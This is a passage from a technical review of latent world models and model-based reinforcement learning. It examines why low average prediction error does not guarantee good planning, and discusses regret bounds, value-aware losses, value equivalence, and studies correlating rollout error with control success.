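The outer steps hold because no predicted cost is off by more than $g$, and the middle step holds because the planner chose the lowest predicted cost. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* proves the resulting bound, that the regret $D(\hat u) - D(u^*)$ is at most $2g$. The regret can equal $2g$. For example, if two candidates have true costs of 1 and 3 and the model predicts 2 for both, $g$ is 1, and a planner that chooses the second candidate has a regret of 2.

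Reducing rollout error lowers the bound on regret, which is an argument for accuracy. By the triangle inequality, a candidate's cost gap is no larger than its rollout error, so if the rollout error is at most 0.25 for every candidate, the regret is at most 0.5. Real planners also search imperfectly. If the cost gap is at most $g$ for every candidate and the search stops at a candidate whose predicted cost is $\eta$ above the lowest available, the regret is at most $2g + \eta$ by the same steps.

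Regret here is measured in latent distance. If the encoder places an unsolved scene close to the goal, an agent can have zero regret by this measure and still fail the task.

### Why the average over training data gives no such limit

The gap $g$ is a maximum over candidates, most of which nobody has ever tried. The L2 error is an average over recordings.

If every state the candidates reach also occurs in the recordings, the error on the recordings loosely limits the average error on the candidates. For example, if the candidates visit some states up to 100 times as often as the recordings do, their average squared error is at most 100 times the recorded one. A single candidate can still be much worse than the average. With an average squared error of 0.01 over 9,000 candidates, one candidate could have a squared error of 90 if the predictions for all the others were perfect.

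If the candidates reach a region missing from the recordings, even this loose connection disappears. A model can predict every recorded transition perfectly and still predict anything at all in that region, so its L2 error stays at zero while the cost gap can grow without limit. This is a realistic worry, since Yin and colleagues saw a planner on Push-T select many movements outside the training range.

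This argument proves that a low average error does not guarantee success. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* also concludes from it that the correlation between L2 error and success tends to zero. That does not follow, because a model that has learned well how blocks move may predict better both on the recordings and away from them. The paper's experiments did find almost no correlation across training runs that differed only in random seed.

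A guarantee that does start from recorded data needs a second condition. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give one in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt 2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_M} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right)$$

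$J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ are the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in reality and in the model, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model's average KL error on the data is $\epsilon_M$, and $\epsilon_\pi$ limits how far $\pi$ may depart, in any state, from the policy that collected the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound's leading factor is about 14,000. The model's part of the bound alone then exceeds 100, the highest possible total reward, unless the average KL error is below about 0.00005. Wei and colleagues also note that staying close to the old policy is often undesirable, because the purpose of learning is usually to improve on it quickly.

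### A worse predictor that chooses better

A small two-dimensional example separates prediction error from the choice it leads to. The goal is at $(0,0)$. Candidate 1 would actually end at $(1,0)$ and candidate 2 at $(1.2,0)$, so candidate 1 is better.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Mean squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True endpoint | (1, 0), cost 1 | (1.2, 0), cost 1.44 | – | candidate 1 |
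| Model A | (1, 3), cost 10 | (1.2, 3), cost 10.44 | 9 | candidate 1 |
| Model B | (1.15, 0), cost 1.3225 | (1.05, 0), cost 1.1025 | 0.0225 | candidate 2 |

Costs are squared distances to the goal. Model B's error is 400 times smaller than model A's, yet it makes the planner choose the wrong candidate. Model A puts both endpoints 3 units too high, which adds 9 to both costs and leaves their order unchanged. Model B's errors lie along the line to the goal and point in opposite directions, which reverses the order.

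The twice-the-gap limit doesn't explain A's success, since A's cost gap is large. A sharper form does. Write $\Delta(u) = \hat D(u) - D(u)$ for the signed error in a candidate's cost. The same steps as before give

$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \le \Delta(u^*) - \Delta(\hat u)$$

An error common to all candidates cancels out, so only the part that differs between them can cause regret. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* derives this as an inequality and uses the term "hole" for a bad candidate whose predicted cost is too low. Its claim that only such underestimates matter is too strong. If two candidates have true distances of 1 and 1.2 and the model predicts costs of 1.3 and 1.2, the planner chooses the worse one because the better one's cost is overestimated, though neither cost is underestimated.

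Model A's mistake is harmless only because it is the same for both candidates. If the model had predicted $(1,3)$ and $(1.2,2)$, its mean squared error would have fallen to 6.5, but the planner would have wrongly chosen candidate 2. A planner that ignored the second coordinate would choose correctly with either set of predictions. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) proves that when a planner reads only the variables relevant to the task, errors on the other variables never change its choice.

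### Squared error predicts the average of possible futures

Sometimes the same latent state and action can lead to different outcomes. The environment may be random, or the images may hide something that matters, such as the block's speed. Call the random outcome $Z$. For any single prediction $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|c - Z\|^2 = \|c - \mathbb{E}Z\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ is the average squared distance of the outcome from its mean. The L2 error is therefore lowest when the model predicts the average outcome, even if that outcome never occurs.

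Suppose an object must stop at position 0. A hard push sends it to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a gentle push always leaves it at 0.5. The L2-optimal prediction for the hard push is the mean, 0, so the planner chooses the hard push, even though it always misses by 1 and the gentle push misses by only 0.5.

When $c$ is the goal, the formula gives the expected squared distance to the goal as the squared distance from the goal to the average outcome, plus the variance. A planner that uses only the average outcome leaves out the variance, so it underestimates the expected squared distance for risky actions. This doesn't change the ranking if all candidate actions have the same variance.

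The L2 error can even be lower for the worse model here. A model that randomly predicts −1 or +1, matching the world's behavior, has an expected squared error of 2, while a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1. But over many samples, the random model gives the planner the correct average cost. A model that always predicts +1 also has an expected error of 2 and gives the correct cost.

Some world models use diffusion, which can represent several distinct futures. According to Terver and colleagues, deterministic latent models give up some of this ability in exchange for less computation and a more abstract representation. How much this loss matters depends on whether the uncertainty differs between the agent's available actions.

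### The optimizer's curse

When a planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost out of many, the true cost is usually higher than predicted, even if the predictions are right on average. This is because the chosen candidate is likely to be one whose cost was underestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose 300 candidates have a true cost of 10 and one more has a true cost of 9. The model predicts the better candidate's cost exactly, but its predictions for the others have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of those 300 predictions will average about 7.1, so the planner will almost always choose one of the worse candidates and get a true cost of 10.

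With 300 worse candidates, the planner picks the better one about 88% of the time if the prediction error has a standard deviation of 0.3, and practically always if it is 0.1. Widening the search to 9,000 worse candidates lowers the share of correct choices at a standard deviation of 0.3 to about 2%.

In practice, similar action sequences share most of their errors, so 9,000 candidates give far fewer than 9,000 independent chances for a plan to look good by luck. But shared errors can also make a whole region of plans look good, and the cross-entropy method then draws its later candidates from that region.

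Policies trained inside a model face the same problem. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mismatched No More* that such a policy may learn to visit the small fraction of states where an accurate model makes mistakes, or may never visit the states where an inaccurate model is wrong.

### Training the model and the policy on one objective

Eysenbach and colleagues address this problem by training the model and the policy on the same objective. Let $p$ be the real probability of a transition and $q$ the model's probability. They replace the reward $r$, which must be positive, with

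$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p}{q} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

and prove that, for any model and any policy,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\right]$$

The term $\log(p/q)$ penalizes transitions that are more likely under the model than in reality, so the policy gains little by exploiting them. Changing the policy or the model to increase the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the real return.

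In a random environment, the model that maximizes this objective is inaccurate because it weights each trajectory's true probability by its return. If two trajectories are equally likely and have returns of 3 and 1, the best model gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. This optimism may help the agent explore, and the penalty corrects for it.

The agent does not know $p$, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio $p/q$ with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from the model's. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal, and the classifier has little data to learn from in regions with few real transitions. A practical version, which departs from the theory in some respects, performed about as well as earlier model-based methods and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

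### Value-aware losses

If an agent uses a model only to compute values, it makes sense to train the model on errors in value. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a loss of this kind. It compares the average value of the next state under the real dynamics with the average under the model:

$$\ell(s,a) = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\,V(s')\right|^2$$

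For a deterministic environment and model, this is the squared difference between the values of the predicted and true latent states. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the value depends only on the first coordinate. Model A then has zero value error despite a squared prediction error of 9, while model B has a nonzero value error.

Ordinary prediction accuracy also limits the value error, but often loosely. Farahmand notes in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018) that, at a given state and action, the average next-state value under the model differs from the true average by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the largest absolute value, where KL is the model's KL divergence there. A model with very small KL error therefore also gives accurate values. The bound is loose when, for example, every state has the same value, because the difference is then zero however wrong the predictions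 are.

The true value function is unknown during training. The 2017 loss therefore takes the worst case over all value functions the agent could represent, which makes the loss hard to optimize. Farahmand's 2018 method uses the agent's current estimate instead. It fits the model so that the predicted next states have the correct average value under that estimate, uses the model to update the estimate, and repeats.

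*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that earlier value-aware methods did not produce the performance gains expected from theory. It proposes keeping the squared error but rescaling it with the gradient of the current value estimate. Near the true next state, the value error is roughly the prediction error multiplied by this gradient, so the loss gives little weight to prediction errors that hardly affect the value.

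Randomness in the model also causes a problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual loss, computed from sampled predictions, includes an extra term equal to the variance of the model's predicted values. Suppose the next state has a value of 0 or 4 with equal probability. A model that correctly samples 0 and 4 has an expected loss of 8, while a model that always predicts 2 has a loss of 4. Minimizing this loss therefore favors the model that wrongly leaves out the randomness. Subtracting the variance, which takes at least two samples from the model, makes the two losses equal.

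Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict one-step values in a stochastic environment. It only needs to predict a single latent state whose value equals the average value of the real outcomes. That state may differ from the average outcome, which is what L2 training finds. In their experiments, stochastic models still performed better in some environments.

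### Value equivalence and its price

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly when an inaccurate model is good enough. Value-based planning repeatedly applies an update that estimates a state's value from the next reward and the value of the next state:

$$T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

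where the action comes from policy $\pi$. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions $v$, if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose three positions in a row, left, middle and right, have values of 0, 2 and 4 because the goal is on the right. An action always leads to the middle, but a model predicts left or right with equal probability. The model never predicts the correct position, but the average value of its predictions is 2, the same as the value of the middle, so its update is exactly right. Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with a model gives the same solution as planning with the real environment if the model's updates match the environment's for all policies and for every value function that planning produces along the way.

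This matters most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood training can then miss a value-equivalent model of the same size. They tested this on two small grid games and CartPole. They collected data with random actions, fitted limited-capacity models by either maximum likelihood or value equivalence, learned a policy in each model and ran it in the real environment. Policies learned in the value-equivalent models largely outperformed the others, especially when capacity was most limited.

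If the goal in the example moves to the middle, the values become 0, 4 and 0. The action is then worth 4, but the model predicts 0. The guarantee covers only the chosen policies and value functions. Tests of MuZero, which Grimm and colleagues interpret as a value-equivalent method, have shown this limit on policies other than the agent's own.

Fewer models qualify as the sets grow. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. Requiring equivalence for all four actions and 10 independent value functions leaves up to 36,000 of these free. With 100 independent functions, one for each state, only the true probabilities qualify.

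DINO-WM and LeWorldModel receive their goals only after training, so their models must work for value functions that are not known in advance. If the agent could face any goal, a value-equivalent model would have to be accurate. That is a good reason to train such systems on prediction error, even though a low average error on recorded data does not guarantee good plans.

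## Studies that compare prediction error with control success across many models

The theorems don't establish how often lower prediction error leads to better choices in practice. Researchers can test this by training many forward models and measuring how prediction error correlates with control success across them. The rank correlation would be −1 if the more accurate model always controlled better, and near 0 if accuracy made no difference. Researchers have found correlations with magnitudes from almost 0 to about 0.9. Much of the disagreement comes from which models they compared and where they measured the error.

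### Objective mismatch

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between the loss a model is trained on and the reward the agent is meant to maximize. Their models had no encoder and predicted physical quantities such as positions and speeds. The agent, PETS, planned with the cross-entropy method and an ensemble of probabilistic neural networks. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They measured accuracy by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what happened.

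The relationship between model accuracy and reward depended on the test data. When accuracy was measured on recordings of expert runs, more accurate models tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. When it was measured on points spread over the whole state space, there was no clear trend. A good cartpole controller keeps the pole nearly upright, so a model can be wrong about most other situations without affecting the reward.

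Lambert and colleagues also found a mismatch between prediction error and control success over the course of training. They trained probabilistic cartpole models on data from the whole state space and tested the controller after every epoch, or pass through the training data. Reward peaked at a very different epoch from the one with the lowest validation error, and validation error was still falling slowly after 500 epochs.

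They also took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for new weights in its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. A model can therefore become much less useful for control without predicting less accurately. But the search was designed to find this failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

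As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues weighted training toward transitions close to an expert's path, which raised reward when training data were scarce. Models trained only on points very close to the path did worse because they failed to handle the small deviations that a real controller makes. The method also requires knowing a near-optimal path in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find.

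### Runs that differ only in random seed

Results for latent models are similar but noisier. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, the source of the bound on regret by twice the cost gap, tests models much like LeWorldModel. The team trained them on Two-Room and Push-T with either a one-step loss or a multi-step rollout loss, with three random seeds per combination.

| Task | Training loss | Success of the three seeds | Mean |
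|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | one-step | 90%, 86%, 88% | 88.0% |
| Two-Room | multi-step | 86%, 90%, 90% | 88.7% |
| Push-T | one-step | 84%, 78%, 92% | 84.7% |
| Push-T | multi-step | 92%, 90%, 92% | 91.3% |

The three one-step runs on Push-T finished with similar validation errors (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation error and success was 0.024. Within one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest error (epoch 10) solved 90% of episodes, while the epoch 9 checkpoint solved 98%.

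The team then measured accuracy on different states, the ones that the planner's own candidates reach. The $R^2$ of predicted rollouts on these states had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success, so accuracy seems to have mattered in the region the planner searched. Choosing models by this score worked no better than choosing them by measured success, which the team reports as a negative result.

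These numbers are less certain than they look. Every success rate in the table is an even percentage, which suggests 50 test episodes per run. If three models all had a true success rate of about 85%, chance alone would spread their scores at least as widely as 78%, 84% and 92% about one time in seven. The best epoch's success rate is also probably partly luck, because it is the highest of several noisy scores. With 12 runs, a measured correlation of 0.024 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.56 and 0.59, and a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true one between about 0.07 and 0.88.

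The same work also found that a loss on recorded data can improve control. The team added a loss term that required a linear map to recover the physical state from each predicted latent state. Success rates rose by 7.8 points on Cube, where the original models solved about 65% of episodes, by 5.0 on Two-Room, 2.8 on Push-T and 1.2 on Reacher. The gains were largest where the original models had the lowest success rates. The smaller gains may be noise, since each task had only two to four seeds.

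### Five sizes of one agent

TD-MPC2 shapes its latent state by predicting reward and value. It comes in five sizes, all trained the same way on 80 tasks. In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis (2026) compared the five models on cheetah-run, where the half-cheetah has to run fast, and recorded the error in predicted reward and the Bellman residual (the error in the value update).

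Both quantities concern only reward and value, so Vakalis also measured the latent rollout error after five steps. Her measure covers 18 quantities $\phi$ that can be computed from a latent state: the model's own reward and value estimates, and the 16 directions in which the real encodings vary most. The error for each is

$$e_\phi = \frac{|\phi(\hat z_{t+5}) - \phi(z_{t+5})|}{\sigma_\phi}$$

where $\sigma_\phi$ is the natural spread of that quantity, and the final score is the root mean square over all quantities and starting points. A score of 1 means that the errors are about as large as the natural variation.

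| Parameters | Return | Normalized rollout error | Reward error | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 2.65 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 | 1.33 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 2.78 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 2.67 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 | 6.73 |
| Rank correlation with return | | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

Most of the normalized rollout error's large advantage over the other two errors comes from dividing by the spread. When Vakalis normalized the reward error in the same way, its correlation with return became −0.90, and reward and value errors together reached −1.00. The table is therefore good evidence against comparing raw errors between models with different scales, but it gives little reason to prefer latent-state errors to reward and value errors.

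All five models also performed badly. TD-MPC2 scored 887 on the same task in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), so the sweep compares only poor controllers. With only five models, a random ordering would give a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction about one time in twelve. Vakalis reports a narrow confidence interval, from −0.90 to −0.70, but she obtained it by resampling the 1,500 test points for each model, so it does not reflect the small number of models. The largest model did well on two other tasks, walking and reaching, where it earned returns of about 800 to 930 and had low rollout errors. Over several tasks and all model sizes, the correlation between rollout error and return was −0.49.

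Vakalis (2026) repeats the sweep in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* and describes the largest model's reward fit as among the best, although its reward error in the table is the highest of the five models. In a more informative new test, she applied pairs of slightly different action sequences from the same starting state, both in the simulator and in three LeWorldModel checkpoints trained on the cheetah task. She then used a probe to read the cheetah's speed from the resulting latent states.

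The predicted overall change in the latent state was close to correct, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. But the predicted effect on speed was nearly unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate. A rollout error averaged over the whole latent space would barely reflect this mistake. Despite the mistake, the same checkpoints had less than half the normalized rollout error of a TD-MPC2 agent trained on the task. Five models of another design made milder mistakes. Vakalis did not measure how well any of these models planned, so how the mistakes affect planning is unknown.

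### Rollout error relative to what the task tolerates

An error of a given size can be harmless when an agent crosses a room and fatal when it places an object. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, therefore measure the error against the precision that the task requires, and combine it with two other measurements:

$$\text{VIScore} = \text{erf}\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{tol}}}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\cdot \min\!\left(\frac{m}{82},\,1\right)\cdot (1-\hat p)$$

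The factor on the left, veracity, compares the rollout error $\sigma$ after five model steps with $d_{\text{tol}}$, the latent distance that corresponds to the task's success tolerance. On Push-T, the tolerance is 20 pixels and 20 degrees. The erf function only scales the ratio of these two quantities to the range from 0 to 1. Like $R^2$, the ratio does not depend on the scale of the latent space.

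The middle factor, influence, measures whether different actions lead to distinguishable futures. It is based on empowerment, $m$, the amount of information an agent's actions carry about the predicted outcome after the model's error has blurred it. Empowerment above 82 nats (a unit of information) does not raise the factor further, because success hardly improves beyond some level of empowerment.

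The last factor, sobriety, tests for the optimizer's curse. Wu and colleagues take 64 moments from expert recordings and set the goal to the state the expert later reached. A small cross-entropy search then looks for actions with a lower predicted cost than the expert's. Because the expert's actions did reach the goal, a search that easily beats them has probably found errors in the model. The share of moments where the search beats the expert's predicted cost is $\hat p$.

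They tuned the score on 137 checkpoints from 14 training runs and then tested it on 103 checkpoints from 33 other runs, on Push-T, Reacher and Two-Room. The score's rank correlation with success across all three tasks was 0.88 in the first group and 0.91 in the second. Within single tasks in the second group, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. On 23 models from four other methods, the correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a probe that reads the physical state. Computing the score takes about 7 seconds per checkpoint, and a 50-episode planning test takes at least 20 times as long.

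Veracity alone, which is rollout error on recorded actions in units of the task's tolerance, did nearly as well. Its correlation with success was 0.81 across the 103 checkpoints. In a comparison of 36 checkpoints, the correlation was 0.70 on Push-T, 0.59 on Reacher and 0.58 on Two-Room, almost the same as for the full score. It stayed positive on every task when Wu and colleagues replaced the planner with each of five alternatives, including gradient descent. These results are strong evidence that accuracy on recorded actions is informative about control success. However, the checkpoints come from different stages of training, so they include poorly trained models that nearly any sensible measure would rank low.

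Cube was the exception, with a correlation of −0.29 between VIScore and success. Wu and colleagues left it out of the combined figures. They explain that the Cube checkpoints differed in success by no more than the noise in a single measurement, so there was no reliable difference to correlate with the score. They add that an episode succeeds only if the gripper closes on the block, which none of the three factors measures. The score is therefore unproven for grasping, which is central to many robot jobs.

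The same experiments show how much success rates depend on the choice of test episodes. LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T was 96% with the evaluation seed used in earlier work, but 91% over three new seeds. The rate for the variant that Wu and colleagues trained fell from 98% to 92%. An evaluation seed fixes the agent's start and goal positions, so researchers who use the same seed all test on the same positions, whether those happen to be easy or hard.

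### Changing one design choice at a time

Terver and colleagues started from a model like DINO-WM and changed one part at a time, rather than correlating results across a finished set of models. They measured success on simulated navigation, pushing and robot-arm tasks. They also trained on real robot data from DROID, but the agent did not control a robot in the main test on this data. The planner received the start and goal frames from 16 videos the team had filmed of a real arm, and plans scored higher the closer they stayed to the recorded actions, counting only the position of the hand. Errors in rotation and gripper control grew during training, even as the plans for moving the hand improved.

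Terver and colleagues trained on 2%, 10%, 50% and 100% of each dataset with the same number of training steps. Planning improved clearly with more data everywhere except in Robocasa, a kitchen simulator that the DROID models had never seen, where the trend was less clear. They attribute the gains to more accurate predictions. A larger dataset also covers more of the situations that a planner's candidate actions lead to, so it can reduce the error on both recordings and untried actions. This may be why adding data improved planning so consistently.

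Larger encoders and deeper forward models steadily improved the score on DROID, which uses real data, but brought no gain in simulation. Terver and colleagues suggest that simulated tasks are easy enough for small models, that large models get too few updates per parameter, or that a larger latent space is harder to search. In support of the last explanation, they found that relative differences in goal distance on one robot-arm task were about ten times smaller with the large encoder than with the small one. When candidates' costs are that close, a small prediction error can change how the planner ranks them.

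Models built on DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from still images, planned better than models built on the video encoders V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues think this is because the DINO features separate objects more sharply. DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only on realistic images. Adding the robot's own position readings consistently raised success. Without them, the arm often came close to the goal and then wavered, because moving a few millimetres hardly changes the image encoding.

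Multi-step training, which worked best with two steps in simulation and six on DROID, shows how a model can plan better despite a larger one-step error. Terver and colleagues argue that a model trained on its own predictions becomes slightly less accurate from true encodings but less sensitive to its earlier mistakes. In the bound on compounding error from the previous section, this raises $\delta$ and lowers the stretch factor $K$. For example, a model with $\delta = 0.01$ and $K = 1.5$ has a worst-case error of 0.21 after six steps, while one with $\delta = 0.015$ and $K = 1.2$ has 0.15, despite its larger one-step error. Terver and colleagues did not measure the stretch factor, so this explanation for why the best number of steps differs remains a conjecture.

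A model combining the best choices, trained with three seeds, succeeded more often than DINO-WM on Wall (79% versus 64%), on Push-T (70% versus 66%) and in a maze (84% versus 82%). Its DROID score was 48, compared with 39 for DINO-WM.

On Wall, two model variants had identical rollout errors on training and validation data. One attached the action to every patch of the image encoding, and the other took it as a separate input. Planning with the second sometimes produced extremely large actions and did significantly worse than planning with the first. Terver and colleagues could not explain the cause. The result fits the argument that two models can make similar predictions for recorded actions but different ones for actions outside the data.

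The researchers correlated planning success on Wall and on the robot-arm benchmark Metaworld with several measurements taken during training, including the error in decoded physical state and the similarity of decoded images. Latent prediction error tracked success best, so developers who can't run frequent planning tests have good reason to watch it.

### Video models and good-looking predictions

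Terver and colleagues found a bug in the public code of V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robots. The code computed the two-step loss wrongly and so trained the network, in part, to repeat its own earlier prediction. After they fixed the bug and retrained the model, it planned much better on the DROID videos, although the images decoded from its rollouts looked about as good as those from the old model.

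Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-In-World*, tested on a larger scale how the visual quality of a model's predictions relates to their usefulness to agents. Their models generate video frames, so they are not latent forward models in the sense used here, but the question is the same. In most of the tests, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposes several plans. The video model generates video of what the agent would see under each plan, and the vision-language model picks one. In one task, the agent moves through a building to identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes without a video model and in 55% to 65% with one.

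Zhang and colleagues found that success was only loosely related to how attractive the videos looked, as scored by networks trained on human preferences. It was more clearly related to what they call controllability, a measure of prediction accuracy defined as how close the predicted frames are to the true ones. They present these comparisons in charts and give no correlation coefficients in the main text.

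Training the video models on recordings labelled with actions usually raised their task scores. Wan2.1 rose from 58.3% to 62.6% on the recognition task and from 38.2% to 45.1% on navigation to a place shown in a photograph. Increasing the number of recordings from 400 to 80,000 raised its recognition score from 60.3% to 63.3%. But the smaller version of Wan2.2 barely changed, and the highest recognition score, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model that had no such training and took its instructions as text. In robot manipulation, the vision-language model alone solved 44.5% of 200 episodes, and adding the best video model raised this to 46.5%, a difference of four episodes.

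The amount of planning mattered as much as the choice of video model. When Zhang and colleagues let the agent imagine about 11 futures per episode instead of 3, its success rate with the video model SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. That 7.6-point gain is larger than the difference in success rate between most pairs of models they compared.

### Why a correlation can mislead

A weak correlation may reflect a noisy test. Suppose the true success rates of a group of models have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a test of 50 episodes adds noise of 5 points. Even a perfect measure of quality would then correlate with measured success at about $3/\sqrt{3^2+5^2} = 0.51$ on average. With 500 episodes, the correlation would be about 0.88.

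The range of models compared matters as much. Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds differ little in prediction error, so luck or small differences in other respects decide which ones control better. Checkpoints from the beginning and end of training differ greatly in error, and the accurate ones usually control better. This could explain why the correlation was 0.02 across seeds but 0.81 for veracity across training stages. Prediction error is therefore a much better guide for deciding whether to keep training than for choosing between two finished models.

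Combining tasks can raise or hide a correlation. If a score is high on an easy task and low on a hard one, the combined correlation will be strong even if the score cannot rank two models on either task. This may partly explain why VIScore's correlation was 0.91 over three tasks but at most 0.84 within any one of them. Differences between tasks can also reverse a trend that holds within each task, so Terver and colleagues averaged separate correlations instead of pooling the data. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so Wu and colleagues resampled whole runs. Their interval for the combined correlation was 0.84 to 0.93.

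The hardest problem with these comparisons is that the models differ in more than prediction error. Longer training improves the encoder along with the forward model. A larger network changes the shape of the latent space, and more data changes both the error and the range of actions the model has seen. A correlation of −0.9 between error and success could arise because lower error produces better plans, or because a better encoder both lowers error and improves plans. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the forward model's error.

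## Experiments that alter the error while the planner stays the same

Researchers can test whether prediction error itself affects an agent's choices by changing only the error. In 2026, Wang and colleagues added noise to a perfect model, and Min and colleagues replaced part of trained models' predictions with what really happened. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026), Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues trained existing models further and compared the old and new versions on the same candidates. In all three studies, much of the prediction error had little effect on which action the planner chose.

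### Moving error between relevant and irrelevant variables

Wang and colleagues built a small game in which they knew exactly which information is needed to make good decisions. An agent moves on an 8 by 8 grid divided in two by a wall. It has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the only door in the wall and reach a goal on the other side. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions: a color bit that stays fixed during an episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two randomly moving objects. The game has no images or encoder, so the twelve numbers stand in for the latent state.

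The planner simulates all 256 sequences of four moves and scores each predicted end state with the exact value function, which Wang and colleagues computed in advance. The value function uses only the six relevant numbers, with positions rounded to whole cells. The agent makes the first move of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again from the true state.

Each forward model applies the true rules of the game and then adds random noise to the predicted state. Wang and colleagues combined eight levels of noise on the relevant numbers with six levels on the irrelevant ones, which gave 48 models. They measured each model's total error, meaning the squared error averaged over all twelve numbers and ten rollout steps. They also measured its decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE):

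$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

The weight $w_j$ is zero for the irrelevant numbers. For the others, it reflects how much the true value changes when that number changes. Equal weights gave the same rank correlation with success.

| Model | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
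| Noise on irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The two noisy models differ by about 1% in total error and by 60 percentage points in success rate, over 300 episodes each. Across all 48 noise models and seven trained neural networks, the rank correlation with success rate was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE.

Part of this result follows from the design, because noise on numbers that the planner never uses cannot change its choice. The weak correlation for total error also depends on how much irrelevant noise the 48 models contain. Among the eight models without irrelevant noise, success never rises as total error increases, and it falls from 97% at an error of 0.020 to 37% at 0.138. Including models with heavy irrelevant noise hides this trend, because that noise raises total error to as much as almost 1.9 without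 affecting success. The correlation of −0.25 is therefore a poor guide to the correlation among naturally trained models.

Small errors on the relevant numbers were also harmless. Success stayed at 97% with position noise of up to 0.1 cells per step, because a predicted position that is off by a small fraction of a cell usually still rounds to the correct cell. Success fell to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3. Noise accumulates over imagined steps, so these errors did more harm when the planner looked further ahead.

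### A different task and a rare event

Which errors matter depends on the task. Wang and colleagues added a second task to the same world, in which the color bit decides which of two cells is the goal, and entering the other cell ends the episode with a penalty. They compared a model with noise on the color bit to one with equally strong noise on the flipping bit. The color-noise model had lower total error (0.310 against 0.333), and both models solved 97% of episodes on the original task. On the second task, the flipping-noise model still solved 97%, but the color-noise model solved only 82%, and its agent entered the penalty cell in 35 of 240 episodes. Developers therefore cannot know in advance which errors will matter for systems that get their goals only at test time.

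A low average error can also hide a failure in a variable known to be relevant. One neural network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent reached the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The planner therefore predicted that every route through the door would fail, and the agent solved no episodes. Yet the network's average error on this variable was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on a balanced mix of random and expert moves.

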